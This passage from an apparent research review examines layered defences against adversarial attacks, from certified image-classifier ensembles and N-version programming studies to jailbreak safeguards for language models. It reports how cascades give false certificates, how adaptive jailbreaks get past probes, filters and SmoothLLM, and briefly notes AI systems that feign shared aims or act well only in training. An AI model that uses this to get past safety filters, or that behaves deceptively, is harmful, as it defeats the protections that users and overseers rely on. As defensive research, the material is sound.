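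*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) calls this rule unanimity and points out that it may protect more than the proof shows, because an attacker needs a single input that fools every model. A majority vote guarantees a right answer if more than half of the models, such as two out of three, are robust to the change. Other ways of combining models need their own proofs. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that cascades, which try certified models in turn, can issue false certificates.

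The proof doesn't cover combinations of the two kinds of change. Suppose one model certifies a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, and the other certifies it to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The first certificate covers a change of 0.1 to a single value, and the second covers a change of one grey level to every value. If an attacker makes both changes at once, the combined change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5 and an ℓ∞ size of about 0.1, which is outside both certificates. Both models might then give the same wrong label.

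Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results allow a rough comparison with multi-norm training. Their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 models had certified accuracies of 36% and 57%, each in its own norm. A system that required both models to agree could rule out wrong answers under the union of norms on at most 36% of the pictures, and on fewer if the ℓ2 model did not certify all of those. Their model trained for both norms had a certified accuracy of 26% under the union, but this is a stronger guarantee because it ensures a right answer instead of only ruling out a wrong one. Even without an attack, the agreeing pair would give the right answer on at most 52% of pictures, the accuracy of the weaker model.

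Agreement rules work best where stopping is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that ran two control programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control its wing slats and flaps. If the programs disagreed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could continue safely using backup procedures.

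### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other. The system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this by asking 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

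Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Some students, for example, forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. A common teacher was not the cause, since every shared fault in a preliminary analysis involved students from both universities. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight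 & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They generated 69 programs using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Of the 210 pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them.

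Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million across all possible groups of three programs. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures individually. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on a wider range of tasks, covering 224 problems, after removing programs that failed three basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs were fully correct, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%. That was only 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and this share fell to 24% when all five came from the same model.

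Failures were also more strongly correlated on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which is a bad sign for security because attackers look for such inputs. No combination did better than the strongest single model in the study, although Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available.

These experiments measured accidental errors in programs, so their figures don't carry over directly to certified classifiers, but they show that separate development isn't enough to make failures independent. Similarly, adversarial examples built against one classifier often work on another. An attacker can search for shared failures, which the experiments found by chance.

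Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven methods for keeping advanced AI systems safe. They rated each method against seven conditions that might make it fail, such as a sudden jump in the system's abilities or a system that pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the cheaper methods train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on supervision by a weaker model. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions.

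Dung and Mai found a better match between debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity. Debate can expose a deceptive system, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. But by their ratings, both can fail if a system behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They call their analysis exploratory, and the ratings are judgements, not measured failure rates. The ratings can therefore help researchers choose which methods to test together, but they can't show how much safer a combination would be.

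### Choosing layers that fail differently

Using different models seems to help more than superficial changes. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, groups of three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently, compared with 44% for groups from different models. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the wording of the instructions made little difference.

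Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail differently. Ghanem points out that the companies may have trained them on the same public data or built them from the same base model. An attacker who poisons a shared dataset could weaken every defence at once. A classifier trained on separately collected pictures avoids this risk, but may still share other weaknesses with the other models.

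Developers can choose different layers more directly by using certificates. A developer who already has an ℓ2 certificate can add a model certified against rotation and use the agreement rule to determine exactly what the second model adds. A second ℓ2 certificate for the same picture would add much less, because the smaller certified region lies entirely inside the larger one.

A second sensor can provide information that the attacker hasn't altered. A sticker may fool a car's camera without changing the distance its radar measures, so an attacker would have to deceive both. But radar can't read a speed limit, and fog or a power failure might affect both devices. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration disabled all three parts of a redundant system.

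### Measures outside machine learning

Defences that don't use machine learning may be the least likely to share a classifier's weaknesses. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) recommend such measures for most companies. A service can require a credit card or an access key before it accepts queries. It can check the model's decisions against rules written by people, and investigate customers whose behaviour doesn't fit their stated purpose. It can also audit a random sample of decisions to estimate how common successful attacks are.

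Query limits work in a similar way. If an attacker needs 1,000 attempts and each account allows 100 a day, the attack takes ten days or ten accounts. Identity checks make the extra accounts harder to get. These limits do little against an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute model and sends only the finished input. Regular retraining may help there, because the attack may no longer work on the new model.

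Raff and colleagues use a simple calculation to argue that many companies shouldn't pay for a robust model. They assume that every attack fools an ordinary model, that none fools a robust one, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth using only if

accuracy lost < share of inputs that are attacks × accuracy of the ordinary model

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of a service's inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

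The result depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does. If it does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same calculation would justify losing up to 48 percentage points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that these harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach. Their model also treats the share of attacks as fixed, although attackers are likely to attack more often if they keep succeeding. They expect cheaper barriers to reduce that share, but support this with case studies rather than measurements.

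They still see a need for robust models when an attacker has stolen the model or its data, or when a company has to give customers a copy of the model. One of their cases is an antivirus program that contained a list of features that marked files as safe. Copying some of these features into a malicious file made the program accept it. Identity checks and query limits wouldn't have stopped this, because attackers could study the program on their own computers.

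Human review can catch attacks that fool a classifier, since a person still sees a panda in the altered panda picture. But Ghanem warns that reviewers stop being independent if they see the model's answer first. In one study he cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer reduces this over-reliance.

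### Cost and complacency

Every extra layer costs money to run and maintain, and brings its own errors. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even make a system less reliable, because it adds parts that can fail.

Layers may also encourage developers to accept weaker parts. Some early supporters of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one suggestion was to order versions by mail from hobbyists. If the miss rate of each of three independent layers rises from 10% to 20%, the combined miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. This is a good reason not to relax the standard for each layer, but it doesn't show that a single defence is safer.

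A developer can judge whether a new layer is worth adding by testing it on the attacks that get past the existing layers. In the example where 5% of attacks defeat all three layers, the third layer stops 90% of attacks when tested alone but only about 5% of those that the first two miss, so it adds little.

Tests of layered defences can't establish extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Suppose a developer tries 3,000 randomly chosen attacks and none gets past every layer. This supports a combined miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million attacks without a miss. Both figures would apply only to attacks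 like those sampled, and an adaptive attacker would look for different ones.

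## Have combined defences for image classifiers held up?

Most combinations of defences for image classifiers have added little protection against attacks designed for the whole combination. One popular way of combining certified models produced false certificates. Better results have come from combinations proven robust as a whole, and from layers tuned to work together.

### Ensembles of weak defences

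He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with white-box attacks and measured the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations that succeeded.

The first combination, feature squeezing, seems well designed. The system runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and flags the picture as adversarial if the three outputs differ too much. Reducing the colour levels removes tiny changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, a simplified version detected adversarial examples on MNIST with 98.8% accuracy.

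The second combination has one network that recognises all ten digits and 20 specialists that each recognise only some of them. An attacker has to make all the relevant networks output the same wrong digit. The third combines three published detectors whose developers never meant them to work together. It raises an alarm if any of the detectors flags the input.

| Combination | Pictures | No defence | Best component alone | Combination |
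|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

On MNIST, feature squeezing forced the attacker to make changes 23% larger than colour reduction alone did. On CIFAR-10, the combined defence looks weaker than colour reduction alone, probably because the attack on colour reduction missed some smaller perturbations that would have worked. An altered picture that passes the combined check will usually also be misclassified after colour reduction alone. The three outputs also differed less for the altered CIFAR-10 pictures than for the unaltered ones, so the detector could not use those differences to identify the altered pictures.

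He et al. call all these perturbations small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where a change of 0.18 spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than one grey level, but generous for MNIST, where a change of 4.76 spread the same way alters each pixel by about 43 grey levels.

The three detectors failed on many of the same attacks. One of them, by Feinman and colleagues, checks whether the activity in the network's last hidden layer looks typical. Adversarial examples built only to get past one of the other two detectors also got past Feinman's 92% or 96% of the time, depending on the detector, so adding Feinman's to either would have stopped very few of them. Examples built against Feinman's detector fooled the others only about 20% of the time, but an attacker can choose to build examples against one of the others instead.

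*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three defences are too few, because weak defences complement each other better as their number and variety grow. It trains many classifiers, each on pictures transformed in a different way, and combines their predictions. This could work if the classifiers fail on different attacks. But a white-box attacker can treat the whole ensemble as one large model. GhostCert did this to a smoothed ensemble of three networks and fooled it on nearly every picture at the lowest noise level.

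### How sound models produced a false certificate

A cascade runs certified models in a fixed order, with the aim of certifying more pictures than one model could alone, and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. If no model can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last model's answer without a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* proves that the cascade's certificates can be false even when every model in it is sound.

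For example, suppose a cascade has two models that both certify at a radius of 0.5 in the same norm. At a photograph x, the first model can't certify its answer and the second certifies "panda", so the cascade returns "panda" as certified. At x′, an altered version of the photograph only 0.3 away, the first model certifies "gibbon", so the cascade stops there and returns "gibbon". The cascade's answer has changed within the radius it certified, so its certificate at x was false.

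Both models' guarantees still hold. The second model still outputs "panda" at x′, but the cascade no longer uses that output. The first model's certificate at x′ also covers x, so that model must have output "gibbon" at x too. The cascade ignored that output because the model could not certify it.

An attacker can also alter a picture until no model certifies it. The cascade then returns the last model's answer, which may be wrong.

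The researchers built an attack that exploits both weaknesses and tested it on cascades of two to seven networks that another team published in 2018. The table shows six of their 15 tests.

| Pictures | Limit | Cascade's stated certified accuracy | Cascade's accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy of best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 96.3% | 11.2% | 95.5% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 65.4% | 7.7% | 56.2% |
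| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.58 | 75.6% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 64.9% | 58.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20.8% | 17.2% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 58.7% | 57.2% | 50.3% |

The paper's headline result comes from the first row. Accuracy was 11%, compared with the 97% that the cascade was supposed to guarantee (96.3% in the detailed figures). In the worst tests, the attack found adversarial examples for almost 89% of the pictures that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. The abstract rounds this down to 88%.

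The attack did much less damage on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on between 3% and 18% of such pictures. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* states that a cascade under attack is almost always less accurate than the certified accuracy of its best single model. This was true in only seven of the paper's 15 tests, all seven of them on MNIST. In all seven CIFAR-10 tests, the cascade's accuracy under attack was higher than the best single model's certified accuracy. However, the single model's score is proven, while a stronger attack could still lower the cascade's. A slower version of the attack reduced the accuracy of the cascade in the second row from 7.7% to 4.9%.

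### A voting rule that stays sound

The same paper proposes a vote in place of the cascade. Every model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. The ensemble certifies the winner only if, for every rival label,

certified votes for the winner > uncertified votes + certified votes for the rival

Within the radius, an attack can't change a certified vote. The rule assumes the worst case for the uncertified votes, which is that they all switch to the strongest rival. Suppose three of five models certify "panda", one certifies "gibbon" and one gives an uncertified answer. In the worst case, "panda" still wins by three votes to two, so the ensemble's certificate is sound. If one of the three "panda" votes were uncertified, "panda" could lose by two votes to three, and the ensemble's answer would not be certified.

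The rule helps only if the models' certificates overlap by the right amount. Suppose three models each classify correctly and certify 50 out of 100 pictures. If they all certify the same 50, the vote certifies no more than one model would alone. If exactly two models certify each of 75 pictures, the vote certifies 75. But if three models each certified a different third of the pictures, no picture would have two certificates and the vote would certify none.

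None of the voting ensembles in the paper's experiments certified more pictures than its best single model. The 2018 team had trained each later model only on pictures that the earlier ones couldn't certify, so the models' certificates hardly overlapped. With equal votes, the ensemble certified 18% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, compared with 53% for the best model alone. When a program chose the voting weights, it usually gave one model more than 99% of the vote.

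They then trained three networks on the full dataset, differing only in the randomness of training. These networks were too similar, and their vote certified 43% of pictures, compared with 46% for the best single network. The researchers left it to future work to find a training method that produces the right overlap.

Other teams average the scores of several networks and certify the result as if it were one large network. This is sound too, but it requires either access to the weights or running every network on many noisy copies of the picture.

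### Do different architectures share weaknesses?

Developers might combine models with different architectures to make their failures less correlated. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how well attacks built on one model work against another. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with normally trained versions of the same architectures. For the main experiment, they built attacks on four small networks and tried them on eight larger target networks, using 2,000 ImageNet images and no queries to the targets. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

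| Attack built on | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 13% | 27% |
| Ordinary network | 48% | 33% |

Adversarial training protected the target networks fairly well against attacks built on ordinary networks but very poorly against attacks built on other adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that this training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so a perturbation that destroys those features for one network also destroys them for the others.

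Pairing a convolutional network with a vision transformer helped somewhat, but most attacks still succeeded. When both networks were adversarially trained, accuracy was 9% for two convolutional networks and 12% for two vision transformers. The overall average was 13%, which implies about 22% for mixed pairs if every pair counts equally.

These attacks could change each value by up to 16/255, twice the largest ℓ∞ limit in De Palma's certified results. None of the models had certificates. The figures might be less severe at smaller limits. *DASH* (2025) also reports that attacks built on one robust model work well on others, in tests that included several convolutional networks and a transformer.

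An attacker who knows that a system has several layers can also build the attack on several models at once. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) explains that averaging the models' gradients tends to cancel the directions that harm only one model and keep those that harm them all. The more varied the models are, the more likely the resulting perturbation is to work on a model the attacker has never seen, so the variety that a defender wants in an ensemble also helps an attacker building substitutes.

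Several teams have tried to reduce shared weaknesses by training the members of an ensemble to differ. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* lists five such methods, published between 2019 and 2022, and notes that they aim to improve accuracy under attack without providing a certificate. The results for these methods therefore depend on how good the attacks used to test them were.

### When one defence undoes another

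Adding a defence can also weaken one already in place. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes two ways this happens. The later defence may overwrite changes the earlier one made to the model, or remove a weakness the earlier one relied on. For example, some developers plant a harmless backdoor in a model so they can later prove they own it, and adversarial training tends to erase that backdoor.

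The Def\Con method predicts conflicts between two defences without experiments. If both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training), it predicts a conflict when the second changes the whole model or all the data. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict only when the first uses a weakness that the second protects against.

Def\Con correctly predicted whether two defences were compatible for seven of eight pairs that other researchers had tested, and for 27 of 30 new pairs that Duddu and colleagues tested. On the new pairs, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to compatible and conflicting pairs, was 81%. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible if they act at different stages, scored 36%.

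Def\Con's three mistakes on the new pairs were all missed conflicts, out of eight real ones. Missing a conflict is more dangerous than predicting one that does not occur, because a developer would go ahead with the combination. Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the three conflicts, which raised the balanced accuracy to 86%.

One of the missed conflicts directly involved adversarial examples. Duddu and colleagues trained networks adversarially and then pruned them, removing some of their parameters to disable possible backdoors. Accuracy under attack fell from 77% to 46% on pictures of clothing, and from 37% to zero on classifying faces by age. None of the settings they tried prevented this. They suspect that the parameters involved in backdoors overlap with those that make a network robust.

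A developer who tested the pruned networks only on unaltered pictures could easily overlook this damage, because pruning raised their accuracy on those pictures. It rose from 87% to 90% for clothing and from 73% to 80% for faces, close to the accuracy of networks with no defence.

Def\Con is less useful for choosing layers against adversarial examples. Of the eleven defences in the experiments, only adversarial training protects against altered inputs, and most of the others protect things such as privacy, fairness or ownership. The method predicts whether two defences interfere with each other, but not whether they fail on the same attacks.

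### Two certified patch defences that check each other

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) combines two certified defences against patches and proves guarantees for the combination. Each defence aims to return the right label despite a patch, not just detect the patch.

One type of defence classifies many partial views of a picture and takes a vote. Suppose a patch can touch at most two of five views, and the classifier labels all five "panda" when the picture is unaltered. The attacker can change at most two votes, so "panda" still wins three to two. Another type covers parts of the picture with masks in two rounds. If the unaltered picture gets the same label wherever the two masks are placed, the method provably recovers that label when somebody adds a patch.

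CrossCert returns the first defence's label and uses the second as a check. For each unaltered picture, it works out which wrong labels a patch in each position could force on each defence. If no patch could force the same wrong label on both, the system will always raise a warning when a patch makes it return a wrong label. Like the agreement rule for two certified models, this proof doesn't assume that the defences fail independently.

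For some pictures, CrossCert also guarantees that no patch can change the label or trigger a warning, so an attacker can't use them to force abstentions. With a vision transformer, up to 45% of ImageNet pictures, 53% of CIFAR-100 pictures and 79% of CIFAR-10 pictures had this guarantee. The tradeoff was that CrossCert guaranteed detection for slightly fewer pictures than the best rival did.

HiCert, the later detector from Zhou and colleagues, extends a patch guarantee to more pictures without a second defence. They also ran patch attacks on pictures that the detectors had failed to certify, and the great majority of those attacks got past the detectors. For patches, the lack of a certificate therefore seems to be a real warning sign.

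### DualShield and image matching

Online platforms use perceptual hashes to recognise pictures they have seen before, for example to block re-uploads of harmful images. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. An attacker tries to alter a known picture just enough that its code no longer matches.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, which protects existing hashes with two layers. Before a picture is published, the platform adds a small perturbation that makes it harder to disguise later. When somebody uploads a picture, the platform compares many noisy copies of it with noisy copies of the original and takes a majority vote, as in randomised smoothing. The first layer is optimised specifically for the second.

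They tested eight hashes on three image datasets and reported resistance to attacks separately from certified robustness. The table gives averages over the eight hashes and, for the attacks, over three size limits.

| Protection | White-box attacks that succeed | Black-box attacks that succeed | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% | available for only two hashes |
| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.25 |
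| Smoothing and protective perturbation | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.30 |

The second layer cuts the success of white-box attacks by almost three quarters compared with smoothing alone. Sun and colleagues ran new attacks against the protected pictures, so the drop isn't just due to the attacker ignoring the defence. However, they don't mention averaging over the random noise when they describe the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues broke a randomised defence that way, so a stronger attack might do better.

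The certificate covers far smaller changes than the attacks used. The attacks were limited to ℓ2 sizes of 40, 90 and 180, and even the smallest limit is more than 130 times the certified radius of 0.3. Spread evenly over one of the pictures, a change of 0.3 is less than a tenth of a grey level per value, while a change of 40 is about 11 grey levels. The evidence for almost all the protection that a platform would notice therefore comes from the attack tests. White-box attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time at the smallest limit and 31% at the largest, where the changes to the picture were also much more visible.

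As in ordinary smoothing, the number of votes limits the certified radius. With 5,000 noisy comparisons and the noise level Sun and colleagues chose, even a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of at most 0.2993, which is exactly the average they report for seven of the eight hashes.

One hash, C-PDQ, also makes the averages look better than they should. It matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without DualShield, so it is useless for picking out known pictures. White-box attacks made the unprotected version miss a match 95% of the time but never succeeded against the protected one, which lowers the average success rate. Without C-PDQ, white-box attacks on the protected hashes would succeed 13.5% of the time on average.

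DualShield also made some hashes more vulnerable to simple edits. For a hash called SSCD, mild changes such as slight cropping or rotation prevented a match 24% of the time, up from 0.5%. An attacker could use these edits without knowing anything about the hash. For two of the hashes, the protective perturbation also left noticeable textures in the published pictures.

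## Have layered safeguards for language models held up?

Some combinations of safeguards for language models have done well in tests, but several safeguards that developers commonly combine stop almost no attacks by someone who knows how they work. Most of these attacks are jailbreaks, prompts written to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. Only the attacker needs to see a jailbreak, so it doesn't have to look harmless to a person. An attacker can therefore change far more of a prompt than of a photograph, which makes defences for text hard to certify.

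### Certificates against added text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many jailbreaks add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a certified defence against these attacks, called erase-and-check. It removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen number d. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

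If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter catches the original request, the system also catches the altered prompt, whatever string the attacker added.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. This was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. Without the extra checks, DistilBERT examined only the full prompt, and an automated attack that added 20 tokens got every harmful request past it.

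The certificate covers only harmful requests, so the system can still block harmless ones. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system let through 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 20-token prompt and up to six added tokens, the filter has to check 7 versions if the added tokens are all at the end, 106 if they form one block anywhere, and 60,460 if they may be scattered. With the small filter, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

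The certificate doesn't cover rewording, because the proof requires the original request to appear intact somewhere in the prompt. If an attacker replaces a word or paraphrases the whole request, erasing tokens can't recover the original. Kumar and colleagues left such changes to future work. The filter may still catch a reworded request, but Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that paraphrases with the same meaning can greatly change a safety filter's score. Their training method reduced this variation by about 58% across six filters, but it provides no guarantee.

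### Certificates against replaced words

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapted randomised smoothing to certify a harmful-prompt detector against replaced tokens. In one version, the system makes many copies of the prompt and hides each token in each copy with probability 0.1. If an attacker replaces d tokens, all of them are hidden in a fraction 0.1^d of the copies. Those copies could equally have come from the original prompt, so the proof can rely on them alone.

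Even if the detector flags every copy of the original request, the proof guarantees only that it will flag at least one copy in 10,000 after four tokens are replaced, and one in 100,000 after five. The system therefore blocks a prompt if the detector flags about 5 copies in 100,000, which limits this version's certified radius to four tokens. In a test with the threshold raised to one copy in ten, the average radius fell to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold using harmless benchmark prompts, but they caution that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

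The table compares the scope of these certificates.

| Certificate | Changes covered | Certified size | Work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | tokens added at the end | 20 tokens | 21 filter checks |
| Erase-and-check | tokens added anywhere | 6 tokens | 28 seconds |
| Smoothed GPT-4o detector | tokens replaced anywhere | 2.02 tokens on average | 1 million samples |
| Smoothed Llama-3-8B detector | tokens replaced after the first ten, in a prompt with padding added | 6.41 tokens on average | 1 million samples |

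The smoothing certificates don't cover added or deleted tokens, and erase-and-check doesn't cover replaced ones, so neither guarantee applies when an attacker replaces one word and adds one string.

A certified radius much larger than two tokens would make little sense for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens they could change before each request stopped being harmful. The average was 2.12, and a radius above that would include harmless versions, much as a large certified radius for a handwritten digit includes pictures of other digits. Longer prompts leave more room for improvement. When they repeated each request five times, the average limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only about 7.

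Other recent certificates depend on further assumptions. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies Llama-3 against a limited number of changed tokens, provided the attacker can't alter the structural part of the prompt. In tests, the success rate of one type of attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a guarantee for models that a company can reach only through an online service.

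An assumption about how attacks behave is riskier than one about which tokens can change. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an early smoothing defence, assumes that a jailbreak always fails once enough of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because the attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and proposes a probabilistic certificate instead.

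Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to certify meaning more directly. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through three safety classifiers and recorded each classifier's internal activity just before its final decision. They enclosed the results in boxes, then calculated the lowest score in each box. In every configuration, some point in the boxes counted as harmless. This proves that the classifier doesn't cover the whole region, but not that a jailbreak exists, because perhaps no real prompt produces that activity. A probabilistic version certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT.

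### Do different safeguards fail on the same requests?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in October 2025 that adaptive attackers have defeated most single published defences for language models. Developers therefore stack several, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether this happens with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They chose a weakly protected model because they could compare failures only if the safeguards sometimes failed.

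Two of the safeguards detect unusual text, one by measuring how low a probability the model assigns to it and the other by looking for odd tokens. Two are probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity at a middle or an early layer. The fifth is a guard model, a separate language model that checks both prompts and answers. The sixth is an instruction that encourages refusal, and the last is SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

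They attacked each safeguard separately on the same 100 harmful requests, three times over, with an automated search that took the safeguard into account. They then compared which requests got through, using the correlation measure φ. It is 0 if two safeguards fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same requests. If a and b are the shares of requests on which each safeguard fails, then

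φ = (share on which both fail − a × b) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose two safeguards each fail on 70 of 100 requests. The table shows one possible result, with the numbers expected under independence in brackets.

| | B fails | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 62 (49) | 8 (21) |
| A holds | 8 (21) | 22 (9) |

Here φ is (0.62 − 0.49) / 0.21, or about 0.62.

Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the model several times with no safeguards, and largely the same requests got through each time, with an average φ between runs of 0.62 and individual values from 0.56 to 0.66. The similar values for pairs of safeguards are therefore not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Five of those pairs scored above 0.62, but by less than 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

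Much of the correlation seems to come from the requests, because the model answers some harmful requests more readily than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ for those 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. The requests accounted for 83% of the correlation under a second statistical method.

The researchers had expected a different cause, that all seven safeguards protect the same model and so depend on the same weak refusal behaviour. They don't claim to have confirmed or refuted this. A proper test would vary the model's refusal behaviour while keeping the safeguards fixed, which they did not do. Some of the correlation could also have come from how the benchmark's requests were written, or from errors by the automatic grader that judged the answers. The experiment can't trace the shared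 failures to particular pairs of safeguards, but that doesn't show the safeguards are independent.

The main finding held when a person relabelled the most doubtful answers and when the attack was of a second type. Too few attacks succeeded on Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, to check the finding properly there.

A high φ can also mean that neither safeguard is blocking anything. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, the guard model blocked 786, but the improbable-text filter and the early probe blocked none. Those two let the model's own answer through every time, so their φ was exactly 1.

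### What the stack achieved, and what it blocked by mistake

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Vicuna-7B, and how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered. In the second type of attack, another language model rewrites the request. This type used only a thirtieth as many attempts as the first, so its lower success rates don't mean it is weaker.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
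|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Odd-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| SmoothLLM | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | not tested | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | not tested | 83% |

A safeguard's score means little unless it is reported with the attack that produced it. The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first attack, and the other six safeguards made no clear difference to the result. It let through six times as many attacks from the second, even though there were far fewer attempts. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they were undisguised, but none of the prompts from the first attack.

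Without the guard model, 57% of attacks got through, but multiplying the six separate success rates predicts 14%. The product is too low partly because each rate already includes the attacks that fail even against the unprotected model, so multiplying counts those failures six times. Counting only the requests on which all six safeguards had failed separately gives a closer but still low prediction of 47%.

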